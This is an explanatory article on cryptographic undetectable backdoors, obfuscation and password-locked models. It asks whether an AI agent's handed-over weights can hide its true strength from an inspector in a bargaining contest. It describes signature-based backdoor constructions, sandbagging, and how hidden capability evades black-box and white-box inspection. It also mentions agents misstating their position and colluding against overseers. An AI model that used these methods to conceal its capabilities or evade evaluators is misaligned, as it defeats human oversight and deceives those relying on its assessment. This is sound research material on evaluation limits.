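# Undetectable Backdoors and Obfuscation: Can an Agent's Weights Hide Its True Strength?

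## Why agents would inspect each other's weights

An undetectable backdoor is behaviour planted in an AI model that the holder of a secret can switch on, but that nobody else can find by any feasible inspection. Obfuscation is rewriting a program so that it does the same work while its code reveals as little as possible about how. Both ideas draw on cryptography, and both matter when AI agents negotiate. Suppose two agents can either settle a dispute or fight it out, and the terms of a settlement depend on who would win the fight. One agent, the presenter, hands over its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as evidence of how strong it is. The other, the inspector, examines them and sees what looks like a weak agent. The inspector then has to decide whether the presenter is really weak or is hiding its strength.

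Strength here means what an agent can do in a given contest, such as a price war or an attack on a computer network, not what it wants or what terms it would accept. A weak agent that cares a lot about the prize may outlast a strong one that hardly cares, so measuring strength alone can't show which will hold out longer.

### What an agent hands over with its weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI agents, turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying numbers by values called weights and adding the results. A simple example is a single unit that takes two inputs, multiplies one by 0.6 and the other by −0.4, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is −0.2, so the unit outputs 0. Changing the second weight to −0.2 makes the sum 0.2, so the unit outputs 1. A large model has billions of weights. A training procedure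 rather than a programmer sets their values, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

A network's weights and its architecture, the plan of which unit feeds which, together determine what it computes on every input. A party has black-box access if it can only submit inputs and see outputs, and white-box access if it has the architecture and every weight. With white-box access, it can run the agent as often as it likes in any situation it can set up, and it can also read the weights.

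*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, notes that a language-model agent can be defined as either the bare model, whose properties the weights fix, or the deployed system, which adds a prompt template, tools and a procedure for choosing each word. Mediocre weights with excellent tools may make a formidable opponent, so even a perfect reading of the weights gives the strength of the bare model but not of the deployed system.

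### Why an agent's word is weak evidence

Handing over a copy of oneself is a drastic step, and the reason to consider it comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when fighting destroys things both sides could have kept. In his example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

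More generally, suppose side A wins a fight against side B with probability p, and let a and b be A's and B's costs of fighting as shares of the prize. If the prize is divisible and neither side is fond of gambling, both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than with a fight. This range has width a + b, so such a settlement exists whenever fighting costs something and the sides agree on p.

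Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree on p. If both are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and $100 cannot cover two demands of $80. Much less optimism is enough to close the range: with these costs, it closes once each side puts its own chances above 70 per cent, because each then insists on more than $50.

Rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon traces the disagreement to private information, which here means what each side knows about its own forces and the other does not. Private information alone explains little, since both sides would gain by sharing it, but the incentive to misrepresent stops them. Suppose B announces its strength, and A demands less if B sounds strong. Then B does best to make whichever announcement brings the smallest demand, whether it is strong or weak. A can work this out, so it learns nothing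 from the announcement. A statement becomes informative only when making it requires a sacrifice that a weaker party would be unwilling to make, as when a state mobilises troops, and such signals can raise the risk of the fight that both sides wanted to avoid.

States sometimes have an incentive to hide their strength rather than exaggerate it, because revealing their capabilities would expose them to countermeasures or spoil a first strike. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. His estimate rested on far better intelligence about Russian forces and on knowledge of how a decade of reform had improved Japan's own army. Together, the two sides' estimates of their chances added up to well over 100%. Japan would have been willing to compromise,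 but it could not correct Russia's estimate by talking. Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

An agent that pretends to be weak could have the same motive. Rivals tend to demand more from a weak party, so pretending makes sense mainly when the agent gains more from surprise than it loses in concessions, or when the rival would take precautions against an agent that looked strong. Formal bargaining models are the right tool for weighing these gains and losses.

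In this theory, two sides may fight even when they have no private information and agree perfectly about their strength, because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain after the balance of power shifts. Inspecting present strength does not solve that problem. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) also argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This objection limits what the mechanism can predict, but a rival still has reason to give little weight to a claim of strength that requires no sacrifice to make.

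Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that the information problem would be worse in a conflict between AI systems and humans. Test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there are no earlier conflicts to learn from, and training produces systems whose plans their makers cannot read. Given this uncertainty, he suggests, a bluff may have more effect than usual. Some of his reasons concern the differences between humans and machines and may not apply when both parties are AI agents, but the difficulty of measuring what a trained system can do may well remain.

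Commercial agents already have reasons to mislead each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, describes agents that misstate their bargaining position to win an agreement, for instance by claiming to have finished a job or by overstating their need for a shared resource. Game theorists call such claims "cheap talk" because making them uses no resources. Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol, agents also publish Agent Cards, structured descriptions of their skills, so that others can find and hire them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that these cards are self-reported, and that posting them on a blockchain preserves a record of what an agent claimed but does not make the claim true.

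### A copy instead of a promise

Inspection is a familiar answer to this problem in markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives the example of a used car whose condition is known to the seller but not the buyer. A buyer who can't trust the seller may walk away even from a good car, and the owner of a good car can't prove its condition just by saying so. The owner can, however, let a mechanic inspect it. Similarly, an agent can give an inspector its weights, which allows about as thorough an inspection as possible.

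In 2022, researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems suggested that such systems might be far better than humans at disclosing private information and making credible commitments. An agent could let its counterpart examine a copy of it until the counterpart understood the agent's commitments. The same procedure could in principle reveal how strong the agent is. The researchers also warned that adopting such technology could be risky for an agent in the early, competitive period when it would matter most, and that computational limits might prevent a counterpart from verifying that the agent had disclosed its true private information.

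That last warning covers a harder problem than fraud about the copy. A presenter might hand over a doctored copy or keep a stronger version elsewhere, but evidence about where the copy came from and what else is running can address that. The harder problem remains even when the copy is genuine, complete and the only one. The inspector then has all the information that determines what the bare model would do in any situation, but may be unable to extract it, just as someone can hold a coded message without being able to read it.

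Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI safety* that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans, who rely on tone of voice, contracts and audits, cannot. He illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his version, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it moves. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and no opponent can exploit either of them, because a CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from its own.

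In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count model weights among the "programs" that players might open to each other, and extend the theory to partial access. They model access as a rule that maps each program the opponent might have submitted to the belief the player receives about it. With full transparency, the player learns exactly which program it faces, while with no transparency it receives the same belief whatever the opponent submitted. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation, which they treat as a danger because agents could also cooperate against the people overseeing them.

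This theory does not settle the question about strength, for two reasons. First, the rules of the game guarantee that the program a player reads is the program that will play, and real bargaining has no such rule. Second, a player who can read a program may still not be able to tell what it does. DupocBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. It therefore treats a cooperative opponent whose cooperation takes too long to prove the same as a hostile one. This works for DupocBot because defection is a safe reply to an unproved claim. An inspector looking for hidden strength has a harder task, because it needs proof that no such strength exists.

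### The floor and the ceiling

A weightlifter proves he can lift 100 kg by lifting it, provided the plates are genuine. If he then tries 120 kg and drops the bar, the spectators learn very little, because he may be unable to lift it or may be pretending so that next week's opponent underestimates him.

The successful lift establishes a floor on the lifter's strength. To rule out a stronger performance next week, the spectators would need a ceiling, a level he has been shown not to exceed. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), explain that AI evaluations can establish a floor. When a system completes a task, such as identifying a class of security flaws, the evaluator knows for certain that it can do at least that much. Repeated tests also support statistical predictions. A system that answers 60 per cent of a standard set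 of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Its performance in a real contest is harder to predict, because the test may be a poor substitute for the contest and the system may do much better outside the test.

The asymmetry arises because an agent can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks, just as a strong lifter can imitate a weak one but not the reverse. Mahran applies this to telling inputs apart. An agent can always ignore a distinction it perceives, but it cannot respond to one it does not perceive. He concludes that passing a behavioural test certifies "at most a floor on discrimination, never a ceiling".

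In a bargain, an inspector can expose exaggerated strength by demanding a demonstration, but an agent that is concealing strength can fail the demonstration on purpose. Weights are therefore especially attractive as evidence of weakness. A physiologist who examined the lifter's muscles and joints might be able to say that he could not raise 120 kg however hard he tried, and white-box access seems to promise a similar examination of an agent. Fearon's condition for informative signals applies here in reverse. Weak-looking weights are good evidence of weakness only if a strong agent would be unable or unwilling to produce weights that look the same. Hidden strength is ability that the presented weights contain but that appears only when a secret is supplied. Whether an agent can have it without the inspector noticing is largely a question for cryptography.

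### The cryptographic tools

Cryptographers usually prove, under stated assumptions, that finding a secret would take an infeasible amount of work. They rarely prove that finding it is impossible. An algorithm is **efficient** if, for a problem of size n, the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Suppose a lock's combination is a string of n zeros and ones. Checking one combination is efficient because it takes about n steps, but trying all of them is not, because there are 2ⁿ. For n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps per second would finish n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take it some 40 trillion years. Adding one digit to the combination doubles the work of searching for it but barely increases the owner's work in opening the lock.

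A **negligible** probability is one that, as n grows, eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. The paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives 1/2ⁿ as an example and 1/n¹⁰ as a counterexample. Although 1/n¹⁰ is only one chance in 10²⁰ at n = 100, it doesn't qualify because somebody who succeeds with that probability can try n¹⁰ times, which still counts as efficient, and will then succeed more often than not. With a probability of 1/2ⁿ, success remains very unlikely after any efficient number of attempts when n is large.

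These two notions together give a precise meaning to the claim that nobody can tell two things apart. Let P be a way of producing honest models and Q a way of producing altered ones. An inspector's test takes a model and answers 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "fine". Its advantage is the gap between how often it answers 1 on models from P and on models from Q:

|Pr[test answers 1 on a model from P] − Pr[test answers 1 on a model from Q]|

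A test that flags 30 per cent of altered models and 10 per cent of honest ones has a useful advantage of 0.2, while one that flags half of each has an advantage of zero. The alteration is computationally undetectable if every efficient test, including randomized tests and tests nobody has thought of yet, has only a negligible advantage.

A **one-way function** is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate. It is easy to compute 61 × 53 = 3,233, and recovering the two factors from 3,233 takes longer. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still instant, but nobody has published an efficient way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, so cryptographers also use other candidates. Formally, a function is one-way if any efficient algorithm, given the function's value on a random input,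 has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces that value. No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Most of modern cryptography assumes that they do, and results about undetectable secrets in neural networks rely on similar or stronger assumptions.

A **digital signature** uses this gap between easy and hard to prove who wrote a message. A bank's customer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. With the signing key she can attach to the message "pay Ben $10" a string of digits that anyone can check against the verification key. If Ben changes the amount to $1,000, the old signature no longer fits, and he has no feasible way to make one that does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) explains that this protection holds even against a forger who has already obtained valid signatures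 on many messages of his choice, and that cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function. Valid pairs of message and signature are also extremely rare among all possible pairs. If a hidden behaviour switches on only when the input contains a valid pair, an inspector could therefore see what kind of input triggers it and still be unable to construct one.

The remaining tool, the **pseudorandom generator**, uses a fixed procedure to stretch a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. No efficient test can tell the output from true coin flips with more than negligible advantage. A 128-bit seed might yield a million bits of output. Cryptographers can build these generators, too, from any one-way function. Training uses random numbers in many places, and a presenter who replaces them with a generator's output knows the short seed behind numbers that look random to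 everyone else.

Strictly speaking, the output is far from random. There are only 2^128 possible seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, and an inspector with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether one reproduces the string. The output passes as random only to inspectors with limited computing power. Statistical undetectability is a stronger kind of concealment, in which the honest and altered models follow nearly the same distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited time would gain almost nothing by examining them.

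## Defining what an inspection of weights must prove

Before an inspector can declare a set of weights weak or suspicious, it needs an exact definition of what it is trying to tell apart. Cryptographers have written one for a simpler case, a classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. In the example from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that labels loan applications +1 for approval or −1 for refusal. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. However, the company has kept a way to get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and can sell this service to applicants.

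### Backdoors in a classifier

The formal definition involves three algorithms.

- Train is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor draws from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ together with a key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that lies within a fixed small distance of x and gets the opposite answer: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

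If h̃ refuses an application for $20,000, Activate might change the amount to $20,013, and h̃ would approve it.

Undetectability is a separate requirement. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every source of data, no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage in telling h from h̃. This must hold even if the inspector knows exactly how Backdoor works, so the concealment depends only on the inspector not knowing the key or Backdoor's random choices. Activated inputs must also be very rare among ordinary ones, because if h̃ made noticeably more mistakes than h on fresh data, counting the mistakes would be a successful test.

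The definition of undetectability has a black-box version, in which the inspector can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which it can also read the weights. White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, because an inspector with the weights can also run every black-box test. In a third, weaker version, the inspector learns only averages, such as the error rate. Rivals get about this much information from an agent that publishes its benchmark scores but keeps its weights private.

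*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* describes a crude backdoor that shows how much the type of access can matter. The model checks whether the last digits of the input contain a password and, if they do, returns whichever answer the input specifies. If the password is 128 random bits, an inspector that can only query the model has practically no chance of finding it, while one that reads the code finds both the check and the password.

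Both papers also define a separate property, non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if watching it work on many inputs does not help an observer activate it on a new input. This matters to a key holder who expects to use the hidden behaviour more than once in front of the same rival.

### The honest baseline

The definition includes Train because a model can only look normal or abnormal by comparison with other models. The choice of Train can determine whether a backdoor is detectable, as two artificial cases show. If Train is Backdoor with the key thrown away, both produce the same distribution of models and no test can distinguish them. If Train always returns the same weights for the same data, an inspector that has the data can rerun Train and detect a change to even a single weight. Real training lies between these extremes because its random numbers can lead to a vast number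 of different sets of weights.

With black-box access, an undetectable backdoor can be built for every Train using digital signatures, provided that one-way functions exist. With white-box access, the proofs cover only particular baselines, such as certain networks with a random first layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* covers a much broader class of models by changing the baseline. Developers may train however they like, but even honest developers then obfuscate the model before releasing it. They use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), after which nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs of the same size that compute the same function. The paper justifies this step as protection for trade secrets and private training data.

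An obfuscated model would stand out from ordinarily trained models, because ordinary training does not produce obfuscated programs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* makes this objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who showed how to produce an obfuscated model that fits its training data, gets everything else wrong and still passes for one that works.

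A bank that orders a model can specify the training procedure. An inspector in a bargain has less control over training because the presenter already exists, and the presenter may claim that it obfuscated its weights only to protect trade secrets. If the inspector accepts obfuscated models as normal, it also accepts that white-box access will not reveal a backdoor of this kind. It can instead treat every obfuscated model as suspicious, but then it will turn away honest presenters with trade secrets.

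Weights that depart from the baseline also do not prove that an agent is hiding strength. They show that the presenter did not follow the expected procedure, but an unfamiliar training method would explain that as well as a backdoor would. Mahran makes a similar point about behaviour. An agent that conceals nothing could do whatever a concealing agent does, so behaviour is evidence of concealment only if one assumes something about honest agents, for instance that honest weak ones make certain mistakes.

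### Restating the definition for strength

In the loan example, the key holder uses the backdoor to choose the model's answer. Somebody who used such a backdoor to win at chess would already have to know the best move. Hidden strength is different because the weights themselves must supply the ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit that capability. A prompt is reasonable if it does not effectively provide the capability itself. For translating French words into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English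 dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from a party that does not know which prompt brings it out.

To create such cases on purpose, they trained "password-locked" models, which learned to imitate a strong model on prompts that contained a password and a weak model on the same kind of prompts without it. One coding model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion unless the password was present. Researchers still use password-locked models to study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). However, nothing guarantees that an inspector cannot find the lock. In this usage, whether a capability is hidden depends on what a party knows, not on what it could find out.

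Combining the two ideas gives a definition of undetectable hidden strength, adapted here for the bargaining problem. Neither paper states this definition, and the theorems about classifiers do not automatically carry over to it. The definition assumes a fixed contest, a low score ℓ and a high score L, say 10 and 90 wins in 100 games.

- WeakTrain, the honest baseline, returns weights w that score at most ℓ in normal play.
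- Conceal returns weights w̃ and a short key. In normal play, w̃ also scores at most ℓ.
- Activate uses the key to attach a tag, such as a password or a signature, to each input. With the tags attached, w̃ scores at least L.

The hidden strength is undetectable if no efficient inspector with white-box access can tell w̃ from w with more than a negligible advantage.

The definition must also require Activate to compute the tag without analysing the game, as a signing procedure does. Otherwise, Activate could be a strong chess program that chooses the move itself and writes it into the tag. Keeping the key short does not prevent this, because a 256-bit tag has ample room for a chess move.

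The model's size could also reveal that the presenter is hiding how strong it is. Playing well takes some minimum number of weights, and an inspector can count them. If honest weak models were all small, a model with 7 billion weights that performs like one with 1 billion would look suspicious. Concealment therefore requires a baseline in which some honest agents are both large and weak, perhaps because their training went badly or they specialise in something else.

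### The limit on statistical hiding

Conceal might try to make its strength statistically undetectable, a stronger goal than deceiving efficient inspectors. A short proof shows that this is impossible if honest weak models lack that strength.

Let P be the distribution of weights that WeakTrain produces and Q the distribution that Conceal produces. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

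d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

For weights that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose only three sets of weights are possible. WeakTrain returns them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and Conceal returns them with probabilities 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.01.

Now take any property that a set of weights either has or lacks, and let S be the collection of all weights that have it. The difference P(S) − Q(S) is the sum of P(w) − Q(w) over S, and it is largest when S contains exactly those weights that are more likely under P than under Q. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total by which P exceeds Q on those weights equals the total by which Q exceeds P on the others. Each total is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives

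|P(S) − Q(S)| ≤ d(P, Q)

for every property.

The argument applies even to properties that no one can check, such as "some key of at most 128 bits raises this model's score to L", even if finding the key would take longer than the age of the universe. Every model from Conceal has this property, so Q(S) = 1. If the distance is 0.01, P(S) must be at least 0.99, so at least 99 in 100 honest weak models have such a key too. The presenter would differ from an honest agent mainly in knowing its own key. Conversely, if only 5 in 100 honest models have a key, at most 6 in 100 models produced by a procedure within distance 0.01 of the baseline can have one.

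Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, constructed a backdoor that fits this description. Anyone with the key can change any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. They prove that the honest and backdoored networks are close in total variation distance, so if honest training yields 99 per cent accuracy, the backdoored network's accuracy is lower by at most that small distance. Honest networks also have such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. A trainer who plants the backdoor knows such a pair, even though the weights have no property that honest weights lack.

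Their definition requires only that the distance shrink towards zero as the problem grows, which is looser than requiring a negligible advantage. They describe an efficient test that achieves nearly the full distance. But if the distance is 0.01, that test would hardly help an inspector with only one model to judge.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because the prompt that brings it out may be hard to find. Perhaps many large, badly trained models contain abilities that a few odd words would release. A presenter could then hand over an ordinary model of this kind and hide its strength by keeping the words secret. But those models were never weak in the sense that matters for the bargain, and the inspector would have been wrong to choose them as its example of weakness.

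If honest weak models have no such keys, then P(S) = 0, Q(S) = 1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible. The presenter can then hide its strength only computationally. This can still work, because an efficient test may be unable to check the property that separates the two groups. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives a similar example, in which a hypothetical ideal training procedure produces classifiers that never change their answer when the input changes slightly. A backdoored classifier could change its answer after a slight alteration to any input, yet no efficient algorithm could distinguish it from the ideal kind.

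Computational hiding relies on an unproved hardness assumption and on the inspector being unable to try every key. At a million keys per second, an inspector could try every 40-bit key in under two weeks, but trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁵ years. The presenter needs a key that is too long to find by this search but too short to encode the ability. Both conditions are easy to meet, because a 128-bit key takes up only as much space as 16 characters of plain text.

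### What the inspector must settle in advance

An inspector should make five choices before starting, because the verdict depends on them: the ability to assess, the level of access, the baseline, the limit on computation, and whether to seek a lower or an upper bound on that ability.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats the specific capability being tested, which may be anything from mathematical reasoning to deception, as part of an evaluation's target. In a bargain, naming the ability means naming the contest, the scoring and the levels ℓ and L. Weights that hide no strength for a price war may still hide some for an attack on a computer network, and no single test covers strength in general.

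The definition must specify the inspector's access more exactly than "white-box" does. The inspector may have only the weights, or may also have the training data and a record of the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* includes a construction that stays undetectable even to an inspector with the training data. It also suggests, however, that existing statistical defences would probably expose backdoors that work by corrupting the data.

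To set a baseline, the inspector has to specify which architectures, sizes and training methods count as honest, and whether honest agents may obfuscate their weights. Ideally, the inspector would also have honest weak models for comparison, because the definition concerns differences between two distributions and a single model provides very little information about either.

The computing budget specifies how much computation counts as "efficient". The theorems describe behavior as the problem size n grows, but a real inspector examines one model of fixed size with limited machines and time. A 40-bit key would protect a presenter from an inspector that can run a thousand trials, but not from one that can run about a trillion.

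The evidence an inspector needs depends on whether it wants to prove a floor or a ceiling on the agent's strength. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates an agent's average performance, which takes large samples to measure, from the best performance it can achieve. A few trials can be enough to measure the best performance, and people can step in to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability, such as a CAPTCHA. The paper calls this best performance an upper bound, but in a bargain it counts as a floor, since the agent might do better with a key that nobody tried. The inspector can prove a floor without any assumption about hard problems, but to prove a ceiling it must rule out every permitted key, including the vast majority that it will never have time to test.

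## What testing by questions cannot rule out

The easiest way to examine a model is to test it in a series of situations and score what it does, without reading its weights. If the presenter's model plays badly in every trial, what the inspector can conclude depends on how often a hidden ability would appear by chance and on who chooses the situations in the real contest.

### Rare situations and secret ones

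Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random test inputs it takes to trigger behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. For example, if a self-driving car's test data contain hardly any snow, the tests show little about how it will drive in a snowy region. If the condition holds for one test input in 1,000, a tester who draws inputs at random needs 1,000 on average to meet it once. A 95 per cent chance of meeting it takes 2,996 inputs, and a 99 per cent chance takes 4,606.

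By the same calculation, after 2,996 random trials without a strong performance, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that strong performances occur in fewer than one such situation in 1,000. This limits only how often the strength appears by chance. It does not rule out strength that the presenter can bring out at will by creating the right condition.

A secret string makes the condition far rarer than snow. Suppose a model plays well only when a particular 128-bit string stands at a fixed place in its input, and the presenter chose that string at random. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings. The chance that a trillion random tests include the right one is at most

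10¹² × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

An inspector cannot improve these odds by using earlier answers to choose later questions. A wrong string gets the answer the model would have given anyway, so the inspector learns only that the string was wrong. A list of guesses written in advance would have the same chance of success. Srivastava proves more generally that if each question has probability ε of meeting the condition, whatever the earlier answers were, then the probability that at least one of m questions meets it is at most mε, however the inspector chooses them.

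The argument fails if the model responds to partly correct strings. If its play improved a little whenever the first bit was right, and a little more when the second was right too, the inspector could find the string one bit at a time with a few hundred questions. A lock that performs an exact check prevents this, but one that a model has learned from examples, as in the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, might not.

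### A lock made from a digital signature

Anyone who reads a network's weights can find a plain password, and anyone who sees the password used can copy it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* starts with a lock that has both weaknesses. The lock divides the numbers in the input into n groups and assigns each group a secret bit, which stands for "odd" or "even". It opens if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even as that group's bit requires. With three groups, a random choice of secret bits gives any particular input a one-in-eight chance of opening the lock. With 2,048 groups the chance is practically zero, yet the key holder can open the lock from any starting input by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone can read the secret bits in the network or work them out from a large enough collection of inputs that open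 the lock.

The paper's main construction replaces this check with a digital signature. It works for any classifier h whose input has room for a signature. The party that plants the backdoor keeps the signing key and builds the matching verification key into a new classifier, h̃. Each input has three parts: w, which holds most of the information; y, a single bit; and σ, a string of n bits. The new classifier works in two steps.

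1. It checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y together.
2. If the signature is valid, h̃ outputs +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1. Otherwise it outputs whatever h would have output on the same input.

In the loan example, the company that trained the bank's model sets y to 0 for "approve", signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ, which might be the last digits of various amounts on the form. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

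To hide its strength, an agent needs a backdoor that unlocks strong play rather than a fixed answer. Such a model would make a strong player's move on inputs with a valid signature and a weak player's move on all others. The paper does not discuss this version, but its proof of black-box undetectability still applies, because the proof does not depend on what the model does when the signature is valid.

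### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

Suppose an efficient test could tell h from h̃ by asking questions, with an advantage of 0.2. Someone with only the verification key could then use the test to forge signatures.

The forger trains an honest model h, adds the check to make h̃, and runs the test on h̃, looking at each question before passing it on. As long as no question contains a valid signature, h and h̃ give identical answers, so the test's verdict cannot depend on which model is being tested. A test with an advantage of 0.2 must therefore submit a valid signature in at least one run out of five. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, so the forger can recognise that question and copy the signature out. This gives it a forged signature with probability at least 0.2, which a secure signature scheme rules out. The same reasoning excludes any non-negligible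 advantage.

The forger in this argument builds h̃ from public material and knows everything about it, so the conclusion also covers an inspector who uses the weights to look for a revealing question. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which h̃ and h answer differently, even given a full description of h̃.

Like any result based on signatures, this one assumes that one-way functions exist and that the inspector's computing power is limited.

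### What a rival learns by watching

A password may be safe to use only once, because a rival that records the input can enter the same password into its own copy of the weights. A signature is valid for only one particular situation, so the rival could not reuse it in another.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares an observer that has only the backdoored model with a second observer that can also have the key holder activate as many inputs as it likes and see the results. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get opposite answers, and the second can't use an activated input it has already seen. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second observer's chance of success exceeds the first's by at most a negligible amount. The comparison is needed because ordinary classifiers often have such pairs too, so an observer might find one unrelated to the backdoor.

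To prove that the signature lock meets this definition, the paper shows that the first observer can do whatever the second can. The first observer generates its own signing and verification keys and puts the verification key into the model. It can then activate inputs itself, so it runs the second observer's method and answers all of that method's requests. The resulting pair cannot depend on a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must therefore exploit an ordinary weakness of the classifier, so it also works on the original model.

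Non-replicability protects the key but does not keep its existence secret. A rival that sees a weak-looking agent suddenly play brilliantly knows that the agent was hiding something, even though the rival cannot switch the strength on. An old signature also still works if exactly the same situation comes up again.

### What the weights give away

The signature lock is hard to find by questioning the network but much easier to find by reading its weights. In its simplest form, h̃ consists of the original network, a second network beside it that verifies signatures, a line that carries the bit y unchanged to the last layer, and a selector that chooses which answer to output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a four-layer verifying network for signatures whose security rests on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The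 first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature. The second adds up these products with fixed weights and applies a sine function, which picks out remainders after division. The third tests whether each result is close enough to zero, and the fourth checks that all the tests succeeded. Adding this verifier does not deepen an original network that already has four layers. The authors hoped that such a circuit would resemble a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that it would go unnoticed.

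An inspector that does not recognise a signature check could still find this part of the network by watching it run. On ordinary inputs, the last unit of the check always outputs zero, so small changes to the weights inside the check do not affect the model's answers. The gradient for those weights (the rate at which the model's error changes as a weight changes) is therefore zero on every ordinary input, which is also why the lock can survive further training. If a strong player sits behind the selector, its weights also have zero gradient on ordinary inputs, because the selector discards its moves. The inspector would find that a large part of the network never affects ordinary outputs. Networks without a backdoor also contain units that never switch on, so inactivity alone proves little, but the inspector can use it to choose which parts to examine.

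Once the inspector has found the selector, it can set it by hand in its own copy and play against whatever player it activates, without a signature. This is a serious failure of the lock if the strength was meant to stay hidden. A presenter could respond by encrypting the strong player's weights, so that they are useless until an input supplies the decryption key. The inspector would then see a large block of random-looking numbers that it could neither use nor explain. But a rival that saw one such input could permanently decrypt its own copy, so encryption gives up non-replicability. Obfuscation would instead try to hide the check itself.

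A hidden behaviour is **unelicitable** if no efficient procedure can find an input that triggers it, and **undetectable** if no efficient procedure can tell that it is there. When honest models contain no such behaviour, an undetectable behaviour is also unelicitable, because an inspector who triggered it would have detected it. But an unelicitable behaviour can still be detectable, since an inspector who has the weights can see the signature lock without being able to write an input that opens it.

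Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, used cryptographic checks to build backdoors into transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An inspector with full access to the weights cannot find the trigger for these backdoors, but the researchers do not claim that the backdoors are completely undetectable to that inspector.

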